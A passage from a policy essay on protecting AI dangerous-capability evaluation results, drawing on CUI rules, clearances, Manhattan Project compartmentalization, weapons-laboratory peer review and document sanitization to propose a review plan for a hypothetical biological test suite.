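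An agency could not protect the step scores by inventing a category called "AI evaluation results". A law, regulation or government-wide policy would have to come first. This limit keeps agencies from improvising labels, as they once did, but it also means that CUI covers only the kinds of information that earlier lawmakers thought to protect, and few of them had language models in mind.

The returned transcripts need particular care because one CUI file on the developer's main network can subject that network to the contract's security requirements. The developer should agree on a separate system for agency material before the test begins.

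### Vague markings and missing dates

Contractors often complain that they cannot tell what is CUI. Witnesses at the November hearing said that inconsistent markings lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. One witness, the co-owner of a precision manufacturer, said excessive marking made it hard to use specialist suppliers, who need full engineering drawings but may not meet the security requirements.

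These witnesses pay for compliance, and their testimony is weaker evidence than an audit that counts wrongly marked documents. But the Defense Department largely agrees with them. Its chief information officer's staff wrote that feedback showed "inconsistent" marking had created "operational friction", according to DefenseScoop. The staff also relayed a recommendation that government offices mark each portion of a document.

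The present rules encourage portion marking but don't require it. If five of the suite's 100 answers are CUI and an agency sends all 100 in one file with a CUI banner, every outside expert needs a compliant system, including those who will read only the other 95. Splitting the file would avoid this with little effort. Recipients must also protect CUI that the sender forgot to mark.

Markings can also last too long. Unlike classified information, CUI needs an end date or event only "where feasible". Agencies must remove controls as soon as practicable, but without a date, no review of the document is scheduled. Holders can challenge a marking they think is wrong, anonymously if necessary, and the rules forbid retribution, but outsiders who have never seen the document cannot use this process.

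### Building a private tier by contract

A developer working alone can borrow the structure of CUI for its own material. It would need an agreement with each evaluator and partner, because no regulation would require them to follow its rules.

The agreement should begin with a short public list of categories, each with a reason, such as "unpublished expert answers, because they save a weapon-maker trial and error". The label "sensitive" alone should have no effect. Instead of requiring a government purpose, the agreement could give access to people who are checking or improving the evaluation. Both the developer and the British institute should be able to approve readers, because otherwise the developer alone would decide who may criticise its test.

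A private tier could improve on the government's most in how it stores material. Two witnesses at the hearing proposed secure online environments in which suppliers could work on sensitive data without building their own systems. If six outside experts each ran a small firm and paid the quoted $200,000, they would spend about $1.2 million in total. The developer could instead give all six a login to one protected system, record who opened each file, and withdraw access when the work ended.

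Every marking should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, unless someone renews it with a written reason. Reviewing all 100 questions at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours a year. The agreement should also set a deadline for reporting leaks and require evaluators to return or delete their copies.

CUI rules forbid using markings to conceal negligence or avoid embarrassment, and a private agreement needs the same ban because a company has a reason to hide a badly run test. The agreement should also leave staff free to report dangers to the authorities and send disputes to someone outside the company. Under the CUI rules, the Information Security Oversight Office arbitrates disputes, and a party that disagrees with its decision can appeal as far as the President.

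A contract binds only the people who sign it, so if an evaluator leaks an answer to a stranger, the developer can sue the evaluator but would need trade-secret law or something similar to sue the stranger. The parties also cannot contract out of export control rules, and agreeing to keep results confidential may bring controlled technology under those rules.

These weaknesses make the middle tier a poor place for the most dangerous items. Neither CUI nor an ordinary confidentiality agreement requires a background check, so the elicitation method and the answers on critical steps need tighter control. If five of the 20 steps are critical, uncleared specialists, including biologists who would never apply for a clearance, could still check 75 of the 100 answers. The developer would have to sort the answers carefully first, because labeling all 100 "sensitive" would either keep those specialists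 out or let them see the 25 answers that most need protection.

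## Choosing who may see the material

Only people who have been investigated should read the 25 answers on critical steps. For access to classified material, American rules require an investigation, a favourable decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The most sensitive subjects also require admission to a compartment, a subset of classified material open only to named people.

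USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* says that a federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor an application for a security clearance, so evaluators cannot apply on their own. A developer with no government work therefore cannot get its 12 evaluators cleared.

### From application to compartment

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and adjudicators decide whether to trust the person with secrets. A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after the job ends.

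A clearance only makes someone eligible. The holder of a document must still decide that the person needs it for their work, and this second check does the most to limit access. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* puts the number of people with Top Secret clearances at about 1.26 million. None of them may read the example suite unless their work requires it.

The Energy Department grants its own Q and L clearances. A Q clearance requires the same depth of investigation as a Top Secret clearance and can give access to Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance requires the lighter investigation used for a Secret clearance. Its holder can read Secret information that is not Restricted Data, but can read Restricted Data only if it is Confidential. If the department classified one of the ten nuclear questions as Secret Restricted Data, an evaluator with an L clearance could not read it.

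Two kinds of compartment restrict access further than these clearances do. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and people read it in specially approved rooms. A special access programme can protect other subjects, such as a new weapon. Under the Obama order, only a few senior officials can create one, and they must find that the threat is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. An agency that commissioned the biological suite could ask for such a programme, but it would have to explain why classifying the suite as Secret would not protect it well enough.

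### How long a clearance takes

According to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, defence contractors wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. The investigation takes 97 of the 243 days and the decision takes 126.

Other sources give much lower figures. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 60 days for the higher level, but this covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, cites a government-wide average of 205 days from start to finish. That average is a poor guide for a contractor because it includes large numbers of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). All these numbers are rough. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports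 that government auditors found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

An evaluator who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 1 January 2027 could expect to receive it around 1 September, eight months later. The model in the earlier example improved greatly in less time.

### Rules for non-citizens

Only American citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. The industrial security rules allow a limited access authorisation for a foreign citizen in rare cases, when the person has an unusual skill that the government urgently needs and no suitable American citizen is available. The authorisation covers material up to Secret, but excludes Restricted Data, intelligence information and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's country.

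The citizenship rule also excludes permanent residents. If two of the eight US persons on the panel are permanent residents, only six of the 12 evaluators could get ordinary clearances.

### Groves and the Manhattan Project

Many of these practices date from the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves ran from September 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes his two basic rules. People could have information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much as the job required. Staff worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. Managers split up factory blueprints so that no reader could tell what the whole factory was for, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

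Laboratories exchanged data under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves arranged one between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's staff were designing the bomb. It covered only data that would help the work at both places, named the people who could exchange it, and excluded several subjects, including production reactors and schedules. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

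The rules were looser inside Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo from the same month in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between Groves's compartmentalization and the free exchange most of the scientists wanted.

### The green water at Oak Ridge

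The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind that explodes, from ordinary uranium. Few people there knew how a bomb worked. Decades later, the physicist Richard Feynman described what followed in a talk, *Los Alamos From Below*.

Oak Ridge staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had left Fascist Italy, wanted to watch them work. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos had to stay there, but he insisted. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

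The Army had considered this danger but misjudged it. Officials knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby.

Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain them. He found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge engineers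 then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

Other accounts support the outline of Feynman's story. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster* places the visit in 1944 at the Y-12 plant and mentions drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons. It credits Feynman with the discovery, though Feynman credits Segrè. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says, less dramatically, that he helped engineers work out safe storage, and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety there. The danger and its correction are well supported. The colonel's five minutes and the claim that the plant "would have blown up" depend on the memory of Feynman, who liked a good story.

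By 1946 officials were handling the same hazard more systematically. The Manhattan District's official history of K-25, another Oak Ridge plant, describes a review of what might go wrong if the plant produced more concentrated uranium. Nearly every emergency the reviewers listed had already happened there, except for a sustained chain reaction. Groves approved the change on condition that the plant followed the precautions of a three-man committee that included the director of Los Alamos.

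The Oak Ridge case shows a weakness in need-to-know. Somebody has to decide which facts a worker needs, and the Army officials who decided did not know that water mattered, so they could not have listed it among the things to tell the plant's workers.

### What secrecy cost and what it prevented

Feynman also describes young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. He got permission to tell them what the work was for, and they finished nine in the next three months. Their rate rose ninefold, but telling them was probably not the only cause. Feynman had also just replaced a distracted manager, and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

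The physicist Leo Szilard made a much larger claim to Congress after the war. He said that compartments had stopped scientists from realising that enough uranium-235 could be produced for bombs, and that the country could otherwise have had it 18 months earlier. There is no way to test this claim, and Szilard was one of the policy's angriest critics.

The compartments did not stop leaks either. There were more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The National Counterintelligence Center says most of the leaks that investigators uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance. Officials writing the project's history in 1944 believed that they had prevented any serious espionage, but Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) notes that they were mistaken.

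But the Soviet Union got its most useful information from Los Alamos, where scientists talked most freely. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team, learned there much of what he passed on. Stricter compartments might have limited what he knew, but they might also have slowed the laboratory, and Groves put speed first.

### Twelve evaluators in four compartments

Suppose the developer divides its 12 evaluators into four groups of three and gives each group 25 of the 100 biological questions, with their answers. It can divide the questions in two ways.

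| | Divided by step | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Each group holds | All five questions on each of five steps | Two questions on each of five steps and one on each of the other 15 |
| One leaker exposes | Five whole steps and nothing about the other 15 | Something about all 20 steps, but no step in full |
| Two leakers from different groups expose | Ten whole steps | Two or three of the five questions on every step |
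| Errors a group can catch | Contradictions between answers on the same step | Uneven difficulty or marking across the steps |

Dividing the questions by step suits a developer who fears that an outsider will learn the whole route, because a novice who obtained one group's file would still be missing 15 steps. If the developer instead fears a skilled group that already knows the route and is stuck on one or two steps, spreading the questions evenly is more suitable, because no evaluator then has all the answers for any step.

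The even spread works only if each answer reveals only a small part of its step. If one good answer is enough to get past a step, a single leaker could expose the solution to all 20 steps. Expert answers are often that informative, so dividing by step is probably safer for this suite. It also lets specialists grade their own subjects. The developer should still separate the critical steps. If there are five, it can arrange the groups so that none holds more than two.

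The order in which the developer assigns the steps also matters. A process with 20 steps has 19 points where one step feeds into the next. If each group takes five consecutive steps, 16 of those points fall inside a group, where somebody can notice that the answer on step 8 won't work after the answer on step 7. If the developer assigns the steps to the groups in rotation, a leaker has less of a continuous method to reveal, but nobody in the groups can check whether each step works with the next.

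Someone has to read all 100 questions and answers to judge whether the 20 steps cover the threat model, whether the answers fit together and whether the total score is meaningful. Giving every group the same five harmless questions would help this reader see whether one group marks more generously than another. Two readers would be better, since each could catch the other's mistakes. An independent panel could also do this job.

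These two readers could leak everything, so they should get the strictest vetting. They also need a convenient place to work. Feynman recalls that the man who reviewed Los Alamos documents for declassification got tired of walking to the guarded library and kept a copy of every document in his office. He stored them in nine filing cabinets that all had the same combination, which Feynman guessed from a mathematical constant.

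### Clearances and foreign staff

Requiring clearances for a whole AI team would do the company a lot of damage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. A company that lost its foreign specialists could not easily replace them from such a small pool, and its citizen employees would still wait months for clearances.

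The people who build a model's safeguards also need to see how it failed. If they lack clearances, a cleared colleague can tell them to block a topic but can't show them the transcript. They would be in much the same position as the Oak Ridge staff when the colonel wanted to give them rules without explaining the reasons.

Groves was willing to admit foreigners. His security staff looked more closely at scientists who had recently come from abroad, then weighed the risk against what each could contribute. A citizens-only rule would have kept out Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, who became an American citizen only in 1944. It would still have admitted David Greenglass, an American sergeant who stole secrets from Los Alamos.

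People who are denied access still have the knowledge they came with. In 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. Vannevar Bush overruled the Navy. In Wellerstein's summary, Bush argued that scientists who posed a risk might be safer inside the project, under an oath and observation. The same reasoning applies to a foreign virologist who could write half of the answer key from memory. It is less persuasive for someone who would learn something dangerous from the key.

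### What a private company can check

A company can verify an evaluator's identity, degrees, past jobs and references. With consent it can usually get criminal and credit records, and it can ask about outside income and ties to competitors. It cannot search intelligence files or ask a foreign security service about an applicant. Someone who lies to a company risks losing a job, rather than the prosecution they would risk by lying on a federal clearance form.

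American law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, but they lose little by this. The CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

A company has more control over how much material each person can access. Suppose all 12 evaluators can read the whole suite and each is equally likely to leak. Vetting that made each evaluator half as likely to leak would halve the expected number of questions lost. The four compartments would cut that number by 58% without any vetting, even after adding two readers who see everything. Compartments would not help if an intruder broke into the server that stores all four files.

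### Signs that a compartment is doing harm

People inside a compartment are badly placed to notice what it is costing them. One of the two readers of the whole suite should look every month for the following signs:

- Groups duplicate each other's work. Three of them might each spend a week discovering the same way of wording a prompt.
- Errors come to light only when an outsider visits, as happened with Segrè.
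- Staff follow a rule and cannot explain what it is for, so they will not notice when circumstances change and it stops working.
- Requests for exceptions keep arriving. Under Groves, staff had to apply for special permission whenever they needed data that the written agreements left out. If the developer approves the same exception every week, it has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.
- Evaluators swap hints privately. Szilard said that important matters gradually leaked between compartments anyway, and sharing of this kind leaves no record of who knows what.
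- Good people leave. The physicist Edward Condon quit Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back".
- Managers use the compartment to refuse requests they dislike for other reasons. British officials found the Americans doing this to them during the war.

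## Checking scientific results that cannot be published

When a scientist publishes a result, people outside the project can check it for mistakes. If the result is secret, only people with access to it can do so, and dividing the work into compartments reduces their number further. The American weapons laboratories have dealt with this problem since the 1940s, and an AI developer could copy some of their methods for checking results without publishing them.

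### A closed scientific community

Westwick (2000) argues in *Secret Science* that American scientists accepted secrecy as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War. Inside the national laboratories they formed a classified community with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist could still present a result for colleagues to criticise, provided everyone present had a clearance and a need-to-know. Scientists also helped decide what left the community. Manley (1950) wrote in *Secret science* that scientists in the atomic energy programme had themselves judged between the demands of security and openness.

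Los Alamos also gained a rival in 1952, when Livermore opened as a second nuclear design laboratory with the skill and clearances to dispute its claims. The government can get a view from outside both laboratories by consulting JASON, a panel of mostly academic scientists who advise it on defence questions. The laboratories must also support a certification of the stockpile every year, so they have to review their evidence even when nobody has raised a doubt.

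### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore was developing an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might destroy missiles. The laser became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Livermore tested the idea with underground nuclear explosions, and most of the results were secret. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into the laboratory's claims twice.

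GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes a dispute that began with a letter dated 22 December 1983 from the physicist Edward Teller to George Keyworth, the President's science adviser. Teller wrote that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear design at Livermore, thought this premature. He drafted a letter that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", meaning a looser match, and added that many physics questions were still open. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and he didn't.

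A year later Teller wrote to two more senior officials about a much brighter design. He told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that one laser module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The design was mainly theoretical, and Livermore had not yet tried it in a nuclear test. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel preferred that he not send this letter either, because it also discussed funding. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left him nothing in writing. He never gave his view to the other official, national security adviser Robert McFarlane.

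*The Los Angeles Times* reported in November 1985 that a device used to measure the laser had a design flaw, and that scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and JASON had all found serious technical problems. In GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the Energy Department responded that the laser pulse was so intense that it interacted with the instrument during the measurement, which left the beam's absolute power in doubt. None of the scientists named in the newspaper doubted that the laser had worked, but its value as a weapon depended on its brightness, which was uncertain.

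GAO agreed with the department that there was no design flaw "as such", but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. It confirmed that Livermore's scientists had raised questions about the accuracy of some data and that the laboratory had reconfigured some equipment. The newspaper had also reported that further adjustments would come too late for a test called Goldstone. GAO saw no need to have delayed the latest test.

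Livermore presented its results to the missile defence office in June 1985 and revised its figures the next month. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had already used the uncorrected figures for the laser's energy and efficiency in an April briefing to the director of the CIA, William Casey. Woodruff disputed the figures and put his case to most of the people who had received copies of the briefing, but he could not get a meeting with Casey. He resigned his post that October.

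The Energy Department later asked two physicists to investigate, a former director of Livermore and the president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. They reported in 1987 that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals, and one investigator noted that the officials concerned did not feel misled. The Sandia president thought Batzel had been within his rights to stop the letters, though Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete.

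GAO's 1988 review did not entirely vindicate Woodruff. It found that Livermore's official presentations, including some of his own, made claims similar to most of those he objected to. About two weeks after writing his unsent letter to Keyworth, he circulated a memo describing two of the three results as in "excellent quantitative agreement". The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about who was right, and nobody had settled how close a match had to be to count as quantitative.

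However, GAO compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official statements without checking whether those statements were correct. The similarity between the two is therefore poor evidence that either was true.

### JASON and the ageing of plutonium

The pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage, or primary. Plutonium decays, and the radiation slowly damages the metal. If a pit deteriorates too far, the primary may release too little energy to ignite the second stage. Martz and Schwartz (2003) pointed out in *Plutonium* that the minimum lifetime of pits was a key variable in planning the size and schedule of a proposed new pit factory, so a lot of money was at stake.

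Nuclear Watch (2006), a New Mexico campaign group that opposed the factory plans, says the government had previously accepted a lifetime of 45 years. In 2004 the group asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to sponsor legislation requiring an independent review of the laboratories' ageing studies and an unclassified report to Congress.

JASON did the review. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, list a series of briefings from July 2004 to June 2006, with separate sessions on the old test data and on the statistics. The panel examined three kinds of evidence:

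- **Records of past underground explosions** that used pits of various ages. The laboratories had measured some critical quantities to within 1–3%.
- **Experiments on plutonium**, including samples spiked with a faster-decaying form of the metal so that they aged sooner.
- **Computer simulations** of how a primary would perform as its plutonium changed.

The laboratories had concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the government announcement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON found credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years for most types of primary, and said that clear remedies for the others were proposed or already under way. The public text appeared in January 2007, but the full report stayed classified. Outsiders could see that JASON was more optimistic than the laboratories but could not work out why.

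The public text does explain the method. Each weapon has a performance margin *M*, meaning the amount by which it exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and an uncertainty *U* in the estimates. Yearly certification demands that *M* be larger than *U*. If ageing wears down the margin at a steady, well-understood rate *S*, and the starting values are *M*₀ and *U*₀, the lifetime is

*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*.

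Suppose a weapon starts with a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 of margin a year. Its margin will exceed its uncertainty for 120 years, or for 110 if a reviewer raises the uncertainty to 4.5. With a starting margin of 5, the same revision would cut the time from 20 years to 10. Small disagreements about error therefore matter most for weapons whose margin is already close to their uncertainty. JASON's most urgent recommendation was that the estimates for such weapons get further peer review within a few weeks, and the laboratories had largely finished that review before the text came out.

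In 2019, at the request of a Senate committee, JASON returned to the subject. The full study was too broad for one summer, so the panel wrote a short letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. The panel found no impending problem in the stockpile, but complained that research on ageing had not been given enough priority over the previous decade. It also warned that the simulations might not be valid for old pits, and urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". The panel put its formal findings and recommendations in a secret appendix.

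Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the government partly justified its current production plans with this letter. The letter's few public paragraphs had much more influence than JASON's earlier multi-year review, and readers could not check the reasons behind them.

A fuller study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), followed in March. It finds gradual changes in the metal, which researchers began to observe after 2010, but nothing that casts doubt on present weapons performance. It describes some statistical analyses of historical data as "difficult, and risky", because the old experiments were not designed to detect specific effects of ageing, and calls for rigorous external peer review of those analyses. A copy of JASON's summary provided on 15 July was marked unclassified, but its entire text was blanked out. The government released the text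 on 7 August and is still withholding the full report.

### What the reviewers needed

JASON's 2007 finding that the old pits would last is more believable because the NNSA, which paid for the review, wanted to make new ones. The critics of the X-ray laser were in a weaker position. GAO described them as programme participants or peer reviewers who generally supported the work. Insiders like these are often the first to find an error, as Livermore's were, but their managers decide who hears about it.

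Reviewers also need the original data. JASON went back to the underground test records and could conclude that the laboratories had extracted all the information on ageing in the data. GAO's auditors had Livermore's files in 1988 but used them mainly to compare one set of statements with another.

A rival laboratory is most useful if it measures in a different way. If a laser beam disturbs a detector, a second laboratory with an identical detector may well get the same wrong answer. The laboratories also have to keep working as rivals. When Los Alamos and Livermore produced a joint assessment of pit lifetimes, they gave up some of the benefit of having two laboratories and left more of the criticism to JASON.

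Dissent needs to reach, in writing, the same people who received the original claim. Woodruff was free to disagree inside Livermore, and he spoke to Keyworth and Nitze, but their files held Teller's letters without Woodruff's answers.

Livermore benefited from high readings because a brighter laser attracted support, whereas an AI developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low score on a weapons test. Reviewers of the example suite should therefore be most suspicious of the model's failures.

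### A review plan for the example suite

The panel for the 100 biological questions could have three members: a biologist, a specialist in test design and statistics, and someone experienced in drawing out what models can do. None should work for the developer or a competitor, and each should get a fixed fee, agreed before the test. After the same strict vetting, they can replace the two readers of the whole suite, so the plan gives only one more person access to all of it.

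| Working days | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Panel | Read the questions, answer key and marking rules; record the score that will trigger stronger safeguards and what will count as an unclear result |
| 5–9 | Developer's evaluators | Run the suite and keep every prompt, transcript and mark, including those from abandoned runs |
| 5–9 | British institute | Run the same questions on the same model with its own prompts, answer key and graders |
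| 10–12 | Panel | Re-mark 45 answers without seeing the original marks |
| 13–14 | Panel and both teams | Trace each large difference to the prompt, the answer key or the marking |
| 15 | Panel | Send its report, with any dissent attached, to whoever decides on the release |

The panel writes down its definitions first so that nobody can argue later about what a "close" result means. Suppose the trigger is 60 and the model scores 57, a margin of three marks. If re-marking suggests that as many as five of the 100 marks could be wrong, the uncertainty is larger than the margin, and the panel should report the result as inconclusive.

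The 45 answers consist of all 25 on the five critical steps and a random 20 of the other 75. At half an hour each, they would take the biologist about 23 hours. If eight of the marks on the other 75 answers were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them 93% of the time. If only three were wrong, the chance would fall to 61%. That chance is acceptable for the less dangerous steps but not for the critical ones, so the biologist would re-mark every answer on those.

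The British institute acts as the rival laboratory. It should write its own answer key, because a shared key would repeat the developer's mistakes. The developer then also doesn't have to send its key abroad. The repeat run should leave out questions about ricin, saxitoxin and militarised agents unless the developer has the necessary export licences.

Suppose a model scores 57 when the developer tests it and 70 when the institute does. If the marking is sound, the higher score should count, because it shows that the model can do the work when prompted well. Averaging the two scores would hide the problem with the developer's prompts, which the panel should investigate.

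Any panel member can attach a dissent of up to two pages. The developer may add a reply but cannot edit or remove the dissent. The developer must also keep a list of everyone who receives the result. If someone later finds an error, the correction goes to everyone on the list within two working days. Under a rule like this, Casey would have received the revised laser figures without Woodruff having to ask for a meeting.

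### The Federation's proposal for the classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409's cyber benchmark has no outside panel of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan (Iris) Liu's proposal for one on 9 October 2026. Liu wants an outside check on the NSA, which both helps to set the standard and applies it. An error could subject a model that poses little danger to delays and restrictions, or let a dangerous one pass without the designation. Developers also cannot see what the agencies are testing or check that the agencies treat every company alike, so some may decide that a voluntary scheme is not worth joining.

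Two other agencies are setting up the benchmark with the NSA, but one of them is too weak to restrain it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third.

Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit organisations usually run. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already do classified work in secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for income.

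The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out the process. The agencies would write the benchmark, and the department would assign a centre to each model that a developer volunteered. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs and write a classified report rating the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". The NSA Director would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the government's approval of cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine the security and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

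The middle verdict is a good idea for the same reason that the panel in the example needs one. The full logs are also valuable because another reviewer could consult them later. But the centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them. Livermore is also a federally funded centre, and that did not prevent the trouble over the X-ray laser.

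The proposal is also unclear about what the centres would check. Liu calls them assessors of the evaluation standards, but in the detailed process they only test models against a benchmark that the agencies have written. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, even a centre that applies it correctly will get a misleading result. The centres should also be able to examine the benchmark and send a written dissent to someone outside the NSA.

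In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the test methods classified, much as export rules have long included public limits for encryption. Outsiders could then at least argue about where the thresholds should be set.

Liu provisionally estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, and proposes a one-year pilot if the money is not available. The memo says the extra step would take time but does not estimate how much. Designation comes before the government's early access period of up to 30 days, so the assessment would add to that period. If the assessment took 15 working days, as planned for the example suite, the first release of a finished model to trusted partners could be delayed by about seven weeks. The developer could shorten the delay by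 submitting an earlier version, but the centre would then have to check that its verdict still held after further training. The department could save more time by signing standing agreements with the centres before any model arrives.

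## Writing a version that can be released

The panel's report on the example suite will contain scores for individual steps and other details that are secret under the classification guide, so outsiders can see only a sanitized version. To sanitize a document, an editor removes or rewrites the secret parts so that the rest can go to people with a lower clearance or none. A careless editor may leak a secret, and even an editor who protects every secret may mislead readers, who have little chance of noticing because they cannot see the original.

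### The stages of a sanitization review

The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an internal order, requires two people who know the subject to review any redacted version of a classified document. A full review of the example suite's results could build on that rule:

1. The author drafts the public version, starting from what outsiders need to know. The nuclear secrecy rules on eCFR recommend putting secrets in a separate classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much as possible. An author who plans for this from the start has much less to cut later.
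2. A reviewer compares every sentence with the guide. The model's total score can stay, but its score on step 7 cannot.
3. A second reader makes the same comparison. Under the Energy Department's order, this must be a different person with authority to declassify. It would also help if the second reader did not see the first reader's marks.
4. The author removes or rewrites the passages that failed. Both reviewers then read the new text, since a rewritten sentence can contain a fresh mistake.
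5. Someone checks the text against the record of earlier releases. Suppose an evaluator has already said in a talk that the model got 49 of the 75 questions on non-critical steps right. If the summary gives a total of 57, anyone can subtract and learn that it got eight of the 25 critical ones.
6. People who disagree with a cut can appeal.

The route for an appeal depends on who objects and what kind of secret is involved. Someone whose request for a declassification review of ordinary classified information is denied can appeal within the Energy Department and then to an interagency panel. For Restricted Data, the department makes the final decision. Employees with access to Restricted Data can also challenge its classification. Their agency must give a first response within 60 days, and they can appeal to the Energy Department's Director of Classification if they are dissatisfied or have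 heard nothing after 180 days.

Those deadlines are too long for a model that may go on sale within weeks. A developer working alone has no appeals panel, so it should let any member of its review panel object to the summary, and someone who did not write the summary should rule on the objection within two days.

### Deleting and rewriting

When text is deleted, readers can see that something is missing, roughly how long it is and what the surrounding sentence is about. Sometimes they can work out the rest. For example, "The model scored 57, three marks short of [deleted]" reveals a threshold of 60. But the remaining words are exactly the author's, and a reader who wants to appeal knows which passage to ask for. The Energy Department also requires redacted documents to be clearly marked as redacted.

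Rewriting hides the fact that something was removed. The same sentence could become "the model scored below the threshold", which is true and protects the number but also conceals how close the result was. A reader might reasonably conclude that the model was nowhere near dangerous, and would see no sign that the sentence had been changed.

Deleting sensitive passages is better than rewriting them in records that researchers will study closely. A short public summary usually has to be rewritten, because a paragraph full of gaps is hard to follow. The rewritten summary should include a notice listing the kinds of information the editor removed.

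### Iraq's weapons in two versions

In September 2002, as Congress debated going to war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The American intelligence agencies usually take months to write an Estimate, which is their joint judgement, but they finished this one in about three weeks. In October they published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents.

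| Subject | Classified Estimate | Public white paper | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | The agencies "assess" that Iraq has resumed production | Iraq has resumed production | Any sign that this was a judgement |
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred metric tons | The thin evidence and the wide range |
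| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme; the Energy Department thinks they are probably not part of one | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; "some" disagree | Who disagreed |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably meant to deliver biological weapons | The dissent and the reason for it |
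| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers and agents | The same, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" | The conditions under which Iraq might attack America |

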